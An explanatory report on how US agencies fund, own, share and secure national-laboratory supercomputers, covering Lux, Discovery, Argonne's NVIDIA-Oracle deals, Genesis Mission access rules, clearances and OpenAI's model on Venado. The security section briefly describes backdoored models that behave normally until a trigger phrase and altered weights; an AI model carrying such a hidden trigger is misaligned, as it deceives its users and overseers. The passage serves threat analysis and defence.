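NNSA's money is defense spending, so it counts toward the White House's $1.5 trillion, and the NDAA authorizes it. The Office of Science's money is non-defense. A single budget agreement can therefore favor Mission and Vision at Los Alamos over Discovery at Oak Ridge, although the same department is buying all three supercomputers. In early December 2026, neither the defense nor the non-defense total was settled, and laboratories funded from each were waiting.

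A large machine usually goes through several annual budgets before it starts running. The department first approves a statement of need, then a cost range, then a firm price and schedule, and it asks Congress for part of the money each year. The project appears in the budget papers under a code long before it has a public name. Discovery was OLCF-6, the sixth major system at Oak Ridge's computing facility, and Doudna was NERSC-10. Readers can follow the annual sums from one request to the next and see when Congress cut or delayed them. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so the department usually obligates the money to the laboratory's operator, which then signs a contract with the computer maker.

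Some of the newer machines did not go through every step of this process. The Energy Department presented Lux, Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with companies that would bear some of the cost, arrangements that do not resemble an ordinary purchase. The Genesis Mission came with no money of its own. An executive order can direct how the department uses the funds it has, but only Congress can provide more.

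The 2025 reconciliation law also funded AI work at the Department of Energy, on a smaller scale. It gave the department $150 million to prepare laboratory data and build AI models with industry, and gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its nuclear security work with AI. Both sums have been enacted, unlike the AI Arsenal, and together they come to less than half the price of El Capitan.

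## Who owns the machines, the buildings and the land

The Energy Department has usually bought and owned its supercomputers, using money it requested from Congress. For Lux at Oak Ridge, and for Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, it has instead offered companies a deal in which the department supplies the site and the scientists, the companies supply chips and capital, and both sides use the machine. The intelligence agencies rent much of their classified computing from Amazon. A "government" supercomputer may therefore belong to the government, to a company, or to an owner that has not been publicly named.

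An agency's control over a machine depends on who pays for it, who legally owns it, who runs it from day to day, and who can switch it off or give it to other users. The table is ordered from most government control to least. The order is rough because the parties to two of these deals have announced them but not published the agreements.

| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | Who holds title | Who operates | Who can switch it off or reassign it |
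|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | Defense Department center, Vicksburg | Defense Department | US government | Army Corps of Engineers | Defense Department |
| Purchase for a contractor-run laboratory | Discovery, Oak Ridge | Energy Department | US government | UT-Battelle, the laboratory's contractor | Energy Department, through the contractor |
| Vendor partnership | Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD and the Energy Department, shares not announced | Not announced | UT-Battelle | Energy Department, but it has committed half the time to AMD and paying customers |
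| CRADA | Naval Postgraduate School system | Apparently NVIDIA | Not announced | The school | The school, subject to its agreement with NVIDIA |
| Classified cloud region | Amazon's planned expansion | Amazon builds, agencies pay for use | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon; an agency can only end its own use |

### Machines the government buys

The Defense Department buys its own simulation computers, including those at the Vicksburg center, with money appropriated by Congress. The government owns the machines, and the department decides what they run. Captain Owen of the Naval Postgraduate School told Military Times that the Vicksburg center is for operational use, whereas his school wants to change and improve the models it runs. Commanders could switch the Vicksburg machines to other work without asking the manufacturer, but they would still depend on that company for repairs and software updates.

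The AI Arsenal would have brought large GPU clusters under this arrangement. Perhaps only part of the Arsenal would have qualified, because the department's budget overview also listed computing that contractors would own and operate.

At the Energy Department's laboratories, the buyer is usually the contractor that manages the site. At Oak Ridge this is UT-Battelle, a partnership of the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation. Under the department's standard contract terms, equipment that UT-Battelle buys with federal money belongs to the government. This applies to Discovery, a supercomputer due in 2028. HPE and AMD won the work through what Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* calls a "competitive procurement process".

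A machine bought this way is easy to reassign. Los Alamos could move Venado to a classified network without buying out any commercial customers. The drawback is that it depends on funding each year. *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Los Alamos made its new machines, Mission and Vision, "contingent upon the availability of appropriations".

### Lux, and what AMD received for its money

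Oak Ridge announced Lux on the same day as Discovery, but described Lux as the first example of a "new commonsense approach to computing partnerships". In Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), a department official explained that under this approach the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital spending, and both share the computing power. Reuters applied this description to both machines, but it fits Lux much better, since Electronics360 places Discovery under the department's older procurement model.

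Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026, so more is known about its terms than about those of the Argonne machines. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the part of the laboratory that runs its largest computers, operates Lux for the department and describes AMD as a co-investor. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is the use of one eight-GPU server for one hour. Half go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half are for AMD's own development work and for outside public or private customers who pay for their time.

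Those 3.5 million node-hours are about four-fifths of what roughly 500 servers could deliver running nonstop for a year. Maintenance and gaps between jobs probably account for the rest. "Half of Lux" therefore means half of the node-hours offered.

The cost shares are much harder to find. AMD (2025) gives a total of $1 billion in private and public funding for Lux and Discovery, and the Department of Energy gives "more than $1 billion." Neither divides the sum between the two machines, or between AMD and the taxpayer. Zhang reports that laboratory spokespeople would not add any detail. Analysts in 2025 priced Lux's GPUs at around $25,000 each, or about $100 million for the roughly 4,000 in the machine, so Discovery probably accounts for most of the billion.

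Outsiders cannot judge the deal without knowing how the cost of Lux was split. If AMD paid half, the public paid the other half and got half of the machine's hours. If AMD paid a tenth, the public paid nearly all of the cost for the same half, though fees from paying customers might recover some of the difference. The facility's page on Lux also does not name the owner, which will matter when the agreement ends and someone has to decide whether the hardware stays.

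The department can switch Lux off, because its contractor runs the machine in the department's own building. Moving the whole machine to weapons work, as Los Alamos did with Venado, would be harder because paying customers can sign up for as long as five years. The department would have to wait for their projects to end or break commitments to them.

### Equinox and Solstice

The Argonne agreement has three phases, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). Oracle was to give researchers immediate access to its existing AI computing, with Equinox and then Solstice to follow. The department described the arrangement as "shared investments and shared computing power" but did not say how either would be divided. E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* pointed out that the department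 also gave no total cost. NVIDIA added only that the partnership model for Solstice includes "industry investments and use cases", which suggests that companies will run their own work on Solstice.

Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, called the computing "sovereign", but in an announcement like this the word doesn't show who legally owns the equipment.

A request that Argonne published in July 2026 gives the best indication of how much private money is involved. The laboratory asked companies and universities how they might help build and finance a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its land. It estimated that the initial phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). It also invited organisations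 to co-fund the center or reserve capacity there. Six billion dollars is about ten times the price of El Capitan and nearly six times the annual budget of the Energy Department programme that pays for open-science supercomputers.

The center is probably Solstice under a broader name. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center, like Solstice, would have 100,000 GPUs, and that NVIDIA had already signed on as "anchor partner" to supply them. Argonne told respondents that it needed a long-term partnership with one or more private firms for integration or infrastructure, a role Oracle might have been expected to fill. So the laboratory was still looking for much of the money nine months after the announcement. The same month, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page described both Solstice and Equinox as "still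 in early stages of development", although the department had promised Equinox for the first half of 2026.

Investors on this scale will want contracts that guarantee them computing time, and each guarantee would leave the department less time to reassign later. Universities are worried about their priority for access. In its reply to Argonne, the Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation warned that even an excellent center would fail the national mission if the process for getting access were slow or opaque (CASC, 2026).

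### The Monterey machine

The Naval Postgraduate School's agreement with NVIDIA dates from December 2024, about a year and a half before the school launched the machine. Owen told Military Times that the agreement began when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed interest in making the school one of the world's leading institutions for AI.

Under a CRADA, federal law lets the company give the laboratory funds, staff, services or equipment. The laboratory may contribute staff, services and equipment in return, but it may not pay the company. NVIDIA therefore presumably gave or lent the machine to the school. Racks of this kind sell for several million dollars. Neither the school nor NVIDIA has announced whether it was a gift or a loan. If it was a loan, NVIDIA could take the rack back when the agreement ends.

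Day to day, the school has more control over its rack than Oak Ridge has over Lux. The school's staff decide who gets time, and no outside customers share the hardware. But the CRADA ranks lower in the table because it depends on one supplier's continued goodwill.

NVIDIA may get several things in return. The law entitles a CRADA partner to the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, on inventions that the laboratory's employees make under the agreement. It also lets the two sides keep some results confidential for up to five years. The school's new master's programme in AI, whose first class has 11 students, will train officers on NVIDIA's hardware and software, and some of those officers may later help choose what the military buys.

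### Amazon's classified regions

Amazon built its first cloud region (a group of data centers run as one unit) for classified work after winning a CIA contract in 2013 worth about $600 million. It now has separate regions for Secret and Top Secret data. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across the Secret and Top Secret regions and GovCloud, a region for sensitive but unclassified data.

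The upper end of that range exceeds the $46 billion that the Defense Department asked Congress for, and Amazon can spend it without an appropriation. But Amazon may spend less than $50 billion, and the announcement did not commit any agency to buy the capacity. Agencies pay for what they use under contracts such as the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which the Defense Department awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 with a shared limit of $9 billion. That is less than a fifth of Amazon's proposed investment, so Amazon is evidently counting on much larger contracts later.

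Amazon owns the buildings and computers, and its cleared employees run them. An agency can stop paying, remove its data or refuse to approve the system for classified work. It cannot take over the hardware, and it cannot stop Amazon from assigning new chips to another agency unless its contract reserves capacity. In exchange, the agency avoids a large upfront purchase, and Amazon has to replace chips as they become obsolete.

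The GPUs that Oracle lent to Argonne's researchers are a modest, unclassified version of the same arrangement. The department expected this part of the Argonne deal soonest. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the computing power would be available "next week" because it already existed, according to FedScoop.

### Private data centers on federal land

In all the arrangements so far, an agency uses the computers. On leased federal land the government may be only the landlord.

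Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Under the order, the Defense Department is to lease suitable land on its bases by competition, and the Energy and Interior departments are to authorise sites on their own land. The Energy Department cited the order when it announced the Equinox and Solstice supercomputers. However, an executive order cannot waive purchasing laws passed by Congress, so the legal basis for sharing those machines must come from elsewhere.

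In 2025, before the order, the Department of Energy began looking for developers by issuing a request for information on data centers at its sites. It expected to use either a long-term ground lease, under which a tenant rents the land and pays for whatever it builds there, or an easement, which is a right to use land for a stated purpose. Private firms would build, run and eventually dismantle the data centers. The sites under consideration included Argonne and the former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

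A much larger plan has since emerged for a decommissioned enrichment site in southern Ohio. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was negotiating to lease a data center campus there. Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, summarises the reported terms, which were unsettled and could still have collapsed:

- The federal government owns the land and the electricity that would supply the campus.
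- SB Energy, the energy arm of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is developing the data center and would run the power plant for a fee from the US government.
- Japan is financing the gas-fired power project under its 2025 trade agreement with the United States. The two governments would share the proceeds from power sales until Japan recovers its investment, after which the American share would rise to 90 percent.
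- OpenAI would be the tenant. NVIDIA would guarantee about $250 billion of financing for the construction debt and the lease, because OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating.
- NVIDIA was separately discussing financing for OpenAI's purchase of its chips, which could reach $350 billion.

The Ohio campus would eventually draw about 10 gigawatts. The 800 megawatts planned for 2028 are already more than four times what Solstice's GPU racks would need, yet the reported terms include no computing time for any agency. The government's leverage over the electricity could let it influence who trains the next generation of models there without owning any of the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which company would get the power, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also approached him about the site.

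The Army's plans are further along, with agreements at two bases and a wider invitation to developers since November. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that an earlier call for ideas from industry had drawn 200 proposals by June 2026, and that the Army was going ahead with data centers and manufacturing upgrades. The main statute on leasing military land requires rent of at least fair market value but lets tenants pay in kind, so a developer might offer the Army electricity or computing time instead of cash.

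The same statute requires the Army to keep the right to revoke a lease at any time, unless the secretary decides that omitting this clause would serve national defense or the public interest. Banks that lend billions of dollars for a building will want the clause omitted. If the secretary agrees, the lease will bind the Army for its full term, which could be decades. If the clause stays in, revoking the lease would return the land to the Army but would not give it control of the tenant's computers.

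### Competition

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 generally requires agencies to let any qualified firm bid on federal purchases and to justify exceptions in writing. The act does not cover CRADAs, which are not purchases, or "other transactions", a flexible form of agreement that Congress has allowed some agencies to use, mainly for research and prototypes. An industry executive told Executive Gov that the Genesis Mission relies on CRADAs, "strategic partnership projects" and the Energy Department's own authority for other transactions. He said companies that would once have competed for a contract were instead contributing in the hope of later revenue.

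The announcements of Lux, Equinox and Solstice do not identify the type of agreement, so it is unclear which competition rules applied. The companies seem to have joined by invitation. In the same remarks reported by FedScoop, Wright said he "reached out to the players in the industry" and offered them a deal involving 17 laboratories and plenty of land. At Argonne, NVIDIA was the anchor partner before the laboratory asked other firms for ideas.

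Because the department invited AMD without an open contest and has not published the cost shares, nobody can show that it got a good price. A reasonable defence is that a formal competition might have ended with the same two companies, since only NVIDIA and AMD sell GPUs of this class in large numbers and the department did deals with both. Competition in this part of government can be thin anyway. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the contracts to manage Energy Department sites drew relatively few offers between fiscal 2015 and 2020. But bidders also compete on terms, and a rival might have accepted 40 percent of Lux's hours where AMD got half, or paid for more of the machine.

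### Dependence on the chip makers

A laboratory that buys a machine outright still depends on its manufacturer. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* reports that Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, needs 64-bit arithmetic to simulate how nuclear weapons behave in flight. By some measures, NVIDIA's Rubin chips are slower at this arithmetic than the previous generation. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's high-performance computing team, called the outlook "a bit stressful". The laboratory is testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli startup, as an alternative. NVIDIA says it remains committed to scientific computing.

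The government also depends on vendors for software, though this is less visible. Large computers need a scheduler, a program that decides which jobs run on which servers and when, and many government machines use one called Slurm. NVIDIA has bought SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in April, lawmakers told the energy and defense secretaries that their departments' procurement documents often require Slurm, and that NVIDIA could use it to make rival hardware harder to run. Lux, an AMD machine that uses Slurm, is exposed to this risk. The danger is limited because Slurm is open source, so anyone may keep using and modifying it. The lawmakers' concern is most convincing for new features and technical support, where NVIDIA could still favour its own chips.

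The department uses more than one chip supplier. Oak Ridge is buying AMD chips, and Argonne's flagship, Aurora, runs on Intel's. The choice can be narrower within a single laboratory. All five AI systems described in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* involve NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's influence comes from holding many roles at once. It is anchor partner at Argonne, a CRADA partner at Monterey and a supplier to Los Alamos. The new Los Alamos machines grew out of earlier design work that the laboratory did with NVIDIA and others, according to Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*. At the Ohio site, NVIDIA would guarantee the finances of a tenant in which it has already invested $30 billion. Joint design lets engineers who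 understand warhead simulations ask for changes before a chip is finished, but it also gives the partner early knowledge of what the government will want next.

Procurement rules for ordinary contracts restrict a firm from writing the specifications for a purchase and then competing for it. For cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), Congress told agencies to review the conduct standards for their own employees, which does not address the advantage a company can gain from working with the agency. There is no public evidence that NVIDIA has abused its position in any of these deals, but the agreements that would show what safeguards apply are not public.

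### The agencies' reply

Officials answer these objections mainly by citing speed. A laboratory may wait years for Congress to fund a large machine while newer chips come out. Wright told FedScoop's audience that he wanted government to move "at the speed of business", and in May 2026 he still credited the Genesis Mission with faster and more flexible partnerships, according to GovCIO Media. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, called Lux the fastest deployment of a computer its size that she had seen.

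Lux partly supports this. The department announced it in October 2025 and promised it within six months, but it opened in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. That is late, but much faster than Discovery, which will not be ready for users until 2029. Private money is only part of the explanation. Lux uses a chip that AMD was already selling, while Discovery depends on one that AMD had yet to release when the department announced the machine. A laboratory with the money available could also have bought existing chips and installed them within a year.

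Private finance has not yet sped up work at Argonne as promised. Equinox missed its target date, and in the summer of 2026 the laboratory was still seeking investors for its 100,000-GPU center. Companies also have budgets and approval processes, and a firm that invests billions will negotiate over what it gets in return.

The agencies' strongest argument is scale. Congress would not provide $6 billion for one machine without a long fight, so if the department wants a computer of that size this decade, it probably has to share one. That is a reason to accept private capital but not to keep the terms secret, since AMD and the department could publish their shares of Lux now without delaying any jobs.

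## Who is allowed to use the machines

AMD helped pay for Lux, so it shares half of the machine's hours with paying customers. Almost everyone else who wants time on a government supercomputer has to apply for it, and each agency has its own way of choosing among applicants. At the Energy Department's open facilities, other scientists judge the applications. At the weapons laboratories, the managers of the nuclear stockpile programme set the priorities. The Defense Department divides its machines among the armed services. The Genesis Mission has since added another route, whose rules are less settled.

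### Open machines

The Energy Department's Office of Science runs its large computers as user facilities, meaning outside researchers can use them. They pay nothing if they agree to publish their results. A company that wants to keep its results private can usually pay the full cost instead.

The best-known way to get time on the machines is a yearly competition called INCITE. Under the facilities' long-standing division of time, it awards up to 60 percent of the hours on the flagship machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Applicants may work anywhere in the world and do not need a grant from the Department of Energy. Outside scientists rank the proposals on merit, and computing staff check that each team's software can use thousands of GPUs at once efficiently. A second competition awards up to 30 percent to work that matches the department's priorities, and facility directors allocate the rest,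 often for short trials. At the Berkeley center that will house Doudna, Office of Science managers instead distribute most of the time to researchers whose projects they already fund.

Peer review only determines who gets computing time for open research. The facilities' rules prohibit classified data and work on designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, regardless of a proposal's merit.

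### Weapons laboratories and military centers

No outside scientist can apply for time on El Capitan. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and their staff propose sets of calculations, typically for about six months at a time. Laboratory managers and NNSA headquarters rank the proposals by their importance to the stockpile. A calculation needed for a warhead's yearly assessment ranks above a more original but less urgent one. NNSA funds university research centers, but gives them time on its unclassified computers instead.

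The Defense Department's simulation centers, such as the one at Vicksburg, serve people already working on defense projects, whether military staff, civilian employees, contractors or university researchers with defense funding. The department awards part of the computing time to a few large projects through a competition. The Army, Navy, Air Force and smaller defense agencies divide most of the rest, and an official in each service approves accounts and allocates its hours. Users need a background check even for unclassified machines. The department has not published access rules for the unfunded AI Arsenal.

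### What the Genesis Mission order requires

President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) requires the energy secretary to build the mission's shared platform, the American Science and Security Platform.

The order does not define who counts as a user. Agencies that take part in the mission must use the platform for research on a list of national challenges. People in new fellowships, internships and apprenticeships are to have access to it, and the secretary must report on the participation of student researchers. Outside partners qualify if they have advanced AI, data or computing capabilities, or expertise in a scientific field, which would cover NVIDIA and most research universities. The order does not mention peer review or include a method for dividing computing time among these groups. The only provision for foreign researchers is a clause under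 which the president's science adviser is to identify opportunities for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

Section 5(c) contains the conditions for outside partners. The secretary must set "uniform and stringent" rules for access to data, along with cybersecurity standards for anyone outside the government who uses the data, models or computers. These must cover classification, privacy and export controls. He must also establish procedures for the "highest standards of vetting" of users and collaborators, but the section doesn't specify what vetters should look for.

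The secretary must also write clear policies on who owns and may license inventions made under the mission, including those from experiments directed by AI. Setting policy for AI-directed experiments is difficult because US courts have held that only a human can be an inventor on a patent.

The tasks in section 5(c) of the order have no deadlines, though most of its other tasks do. The calendar dates below are counted from 24 November 2025, when the president signed the order.

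| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Energy secretary submits a list of at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| 30 days after that list | Science adviser reviews it and coordinates a longer one |
| 22 February 2026 | Secretary identifies the federal and industry computing available |
| 24 March 2026 | Secretary identifies the first data and models, and plans how to add more with suitable cybersecurity |
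| 22 July 2026 | Secretary reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 | Secretary seeks to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026, then yearly | Secretary reports to the president on the platform, its users and its partnerships |
| No date | Standard agreements, ownership policies, cybersecurity standards for outsiders, vetting procedures |

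The secretary therefore had a date by which to show a working platform but none by which to settle who could be on it. (Whether he met the deadlines is a matter for the later section on checking announcements.)

### The rules the Energy Department has published since

The department's most detailed published terms apply to research teams that won money in a competition it opened in March 2026. In July there were 278 winning teams from 342 institutions, and all were to get access to the platform, including its AI models and high-performance computing, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. By October the total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

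According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), US universities, companies, nonprofits and the national laboratories could apply as the lead of a team. Even a small project had to combine at least two of three groups: laboratories, industry, and universities or nonprofits. Reviewers judged scientific merit, but the department could also weigh "availability of computational resources" in choosing winners, so a good proposal might lose because the machines were full.

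In July the department posted model contracts for the winners, the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). They are templates, and the department has since listed a second revision, so signed agreements may differ. They show how it proposed to carry out much of section 5(c):

- **Vetting.** The lead researchers must disclose their other funding and foreign connections. The department reviews each team for foreign influence after selecting it and keeps monitoring it afterwards. It can remove a person, restrict access to data or end the agreement, and the team cannot appeal the result of a review.
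- **Computing.** Teams must follow the laboratory's own rules, including its allocations of computing time. Only approved people on approved devices may connect remotely.
- **Classified work.** Teams get no access to classified information, and the research is supposed to be publicly releasable.
- **Ownership.** Each party owns the models and data it develops alone, and the parties jointly own what they develop together. The government keeps a permanent free licence to use copyrighted results, and a team can keep some data confidential for five years.

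The parties can choose among three ownership arrangements for fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a team trains further on its own data. The developer can own the new weights, or the parties can own them jointly. In the third arrangement, the laboratory would own the model's design and training code, its partner would own the weights, and each would license its part to the other for government purposes.

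For two years after an agreement ends, a team also needs the department's permission to share unpublished results with foreign-controlled organisations. Releases to the general public under a free licence are exempt. A team could therefore publish a model for anyone to download, provided its partners agreed and the model passed safety and export checks, but it would need permission to send the same file privately to a German university.

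Under the clause on classified results, a team that thinks it has produced classifiable information must send it by registered mail to an office in Maryland and restrict access to it for up to 30 days, or 90 if it concerns nuclear materials or nuclear energy. If nobody answers in time, the duty under the contract lapses. The Atomic Energy Act has no such time limit, so a team that then published real warhead information could still be breaking the law. The clause also cites a 1995 classification order that President Obama replaced in 2009, which suggests that officials copied the clause from an older contract.

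In February 2026 the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium, administered by the research institute RTI International (2026). The department called it a "single, coordinated access point" for members, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*, but its role is closer to helping members find partners than to controlling who can use the machines. Teams did not have to join it to win an award, and winning one did not make them members.

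In July the department also demonstrated a single sign-on intended to let people from partner institutions log in to the platform with their home accounts. Logging in does not by itself give a user computing hours. NERSC's *Federated Identity* describes how such logins work at the Berkeley center, which already accepts them from some Energy Department institutions. The system matches the outside account to one the center has already set up, and the user keeps the same files and allocation. The platform's gateway to commercial AI models may be much easier to use than its supercomputers. In the demonstration video, a user picked a model, generated a key and started work.

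### Clearances and need-to-know in practice

Users of a classified machine must have a need to know for particular subjects as well as for the account. Nuclear weapons data has categories, called Sigmas, for especially sensitive subjects such as the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. A designer with a Q clearance may have access to one category but not another. Administrators then put users into groups on the computer, so that two people logged in to the same machine cannot open each other's files without approval.

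This works fairly well for files, which people can label and lock. It's harder with an AI model trained on data from many projects, because the model may answer one user's question with information from another project. The simplest precaution is to limit the model to people who are allowed to see all of its training data, which means fewer people can use it.

### Foreign nationals

Only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance, so almost no foreign nationals use classified machines. The exceptions are narrow. The main one is for British warhead scientists, who can receive some American nuclear weapons data under a 1958 treaty.

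Foreign nationals are common at the open laboratories. The Department of Energy did not require Genesis applicants to be citizens or permanent residents, only to have the legal right to do the work where they would do it. But researchers who win awards still need access to a laboratory's computers, and for that the model contracts refer to department order 142.3B. The contracts define a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen, so permanent residents count. Under the order, a laboratory employee hosts each foreign national. Laboratory officials check the person's identity and immigration papers, consider export controls and counterintelligence concerns, and approve access to particular places, information and systems.

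The rules for foreign institutions have become stricter. In April the department told applicants that a foreign university could join a team if the team showed that no American partner had the same skills. The July contracts bar foreign organisations unless the department grants a waiver. They also exclude any team member owned or controlled by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus, and the department can extend this list on its own authority.

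Access to the weapons laboratories is even more restricted. Since April 2025, federal law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from all areas closed to the public, including unclassified ones, unless the energy secretary grants a waiver.

### Company staff inside a classified site

Parts fail daily in a computer the size of El Capitan, so the manufacturer usually keeps engineers on site. Those who work on the classified system hold clearances, and the government must have found that foreign owners do not control their employer. An engineer without a clearance can sometimes do a repair under escort, after laboratory staff have cleared the screens and secured the data. The laboratory destroys failed storage drives instead of returning them under warranty. The manufacturer's specialists cannot diagnose faults remotely because the machine is not on the internet, and someone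 has to review error logs before they leave the building.

The need-to-know rule is hard to apply to system administrators, since a person with full control of a computer could open almost any file on it. Laboratories therefore want administrators cleared for everything the machine holds, whether or not their job involves reading it.

Once an AI model's weights are installed, laboratory staff can run it without the developer's help. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its models on Venado, and said that researchers with clearances would advise on how the laboratories used it. OpenAI employees without clearances can't see what weapons scientists ask the model or how it replies. To investigate a strange answer, a developer must rely on its few cleared employees and on the laboratory's willingness to show them the conversation.

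### The same request, made twice

Suppose a university professor wants half a million node-hours to train a model that predicts how metals deform under a sudden shock. She plans to use published measurements of tantalum, a dense metal that scientists often study in place of plutonium. A weapons designer at Livermore wants to train the same model on classified plutonium data. The approvals for these hypothetical requests follow the usual procedures.

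| Approval | Professor, on Aurora at Argonne | Designer, on El Capitan at Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Outside scientists rank her INCITE proposal against others from around the world | Laboratory managers and NNSA rank the work against other stockpile calculations |
| Software | Computing staff check that her code runs well on the machine | Computing staff do the same |
| Subject | Argonne checks that the project involves no classified data or weapons design | A trained reviewer decides how to classify the inputs and expected results |
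| Institution | Her university signs a user agreement and accepts that she will publish | The laboratory's contract with NNSA already covers the work |
| Person | Argonne verifies her identity, and reviews her under order 142.3B if she is not a citizen | He needs a Q clearance, the right Sigma categories and a manager's confirmation of need-to-know |
| Connection | She logs in from her campus | He logs in from a secured room on a classified network |
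| Results | She publishes them | A reviewer checks anything that he wants to take off the network |

The professor's slowest step is probably the competition, because INCITE runs once a year and turns down many good proposals. The designer may get computing time within weeks if his work is urgent, but only because he spent months getting a clearance when the laboratory hired him. An INCITE award would not let the professor test her model against the plutonium data. She would need a sponsor at a weapons laboratory, a clearance and a secured place to work, and she might never be able to publish the comparison.

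### When science and security share a machine

A computer that holds classified data can't be open to outside scientists at the same time, so sharing usually means alternating between classified and open use or splitting the hardware. In the 1990s, operators of Sandia's ASCI Red could physically disconnect blocks of processors and move them between a classified side and an open one. NNSA now tends to buy two machines. El Capitan has a smaller unclassified counterpart, Tuolumne, and Los Alamos plans to use Mission for classified work and Vision for unclassified research. Venado switched once, from open to classified use.

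Unclassified work with a security purpose can run on the same machine as open science, under the same rules, so the two compete for computing hours. The Genesis Mission makes this competition more likely because it puts both under one programme, and the executive order that launched it has no rule for choosing between them. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) lists classified AI development as NNSA's part of the effort.

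The decision would probably go to the energy secretary, who sets the mission's priorities. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, runs the mission day to day, but he does not run the weapons laboratories. Congress made NNSA partly independent within the department, so only the secretary and deputy secretary can overrule its administrator. Gil could not order Livermore to give up time on Tuolumne on his own authority, and NNSA could not take hours on Aurora for itself. The president's science adviser has "general leadership" of the mission, which lets him issue guidance but does not clearly let him allocate computing time.

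Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil rejects claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Even if he is right, the mission could still displace other research by taking a larger share of the computing hours.

Scientists who lost time this way would have little recourse because the order creates no legally enforceable rights. AMD and the paying customers on Lux are in a stronger position because they have agreements with the department. If officials needed more of that machine for urgent security work, they could most easily take the hours from researchers who use it for free.

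## How the buildings, networks and model weights are protected

Approving users does not stop foreign intelligence services, which won't apply for accounts, or dishonest employees, who already have them, so agencies also rely on guarded buildings, separate networks and rules about what anyone may carry in or out. Most of those rules grew out of protecting paper documents and intercepted messages. They are hard to apply to AI models, because a model that was very expensive to train can be copied as a single file, and hundreds of people want to use it all day.

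### What there is to steal or sabotage

Classified data is the oldest target. A spy only has to read it to cause harm, and the government can't undo the disclosure. On a weapons laboratory's supercomputer, this data includes Restricted Data that could help another country build a warhead.

Model weights are a newer security concern. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's usage limits and without paying to train it. If a laboratory has trained the model further on its own records, the weights may also reveal secrets, since researchers have gotten language models to repeat passages of their training text word for word. An attacker might instead alter the weights and leave them in place. Developers can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in a prompt, and nobody can find such a backdoor by reading through a trillion weights.

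Every calculation passes through the chips, so tampering with them or their firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls them) could corrupt or leak the results.

Foreign intelligence services have money and patience but must first gain access, which insiders already have. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all took classified material from workplaces that the government had accredited to hold it. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software, and the Energy Department was one of thousands of customers that installed it. The department reported finding the code only on its business networks, which are separate from those used for weapons work.

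The methods that make AI training work are valuable but aren't stored in any one file. People can pass them on in a short conversation or pick them up from a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal them. The government would face this problem if the Defense Department trained its own models, as it proposed to do with the AI Arsenal.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

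The best-documented case of a company's model entering a classified cluster is OpenAI's at Los Alamos. In January 2025 the company promised to work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado and to selectively review uses in nuclear security, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). The model was o3. In May an OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

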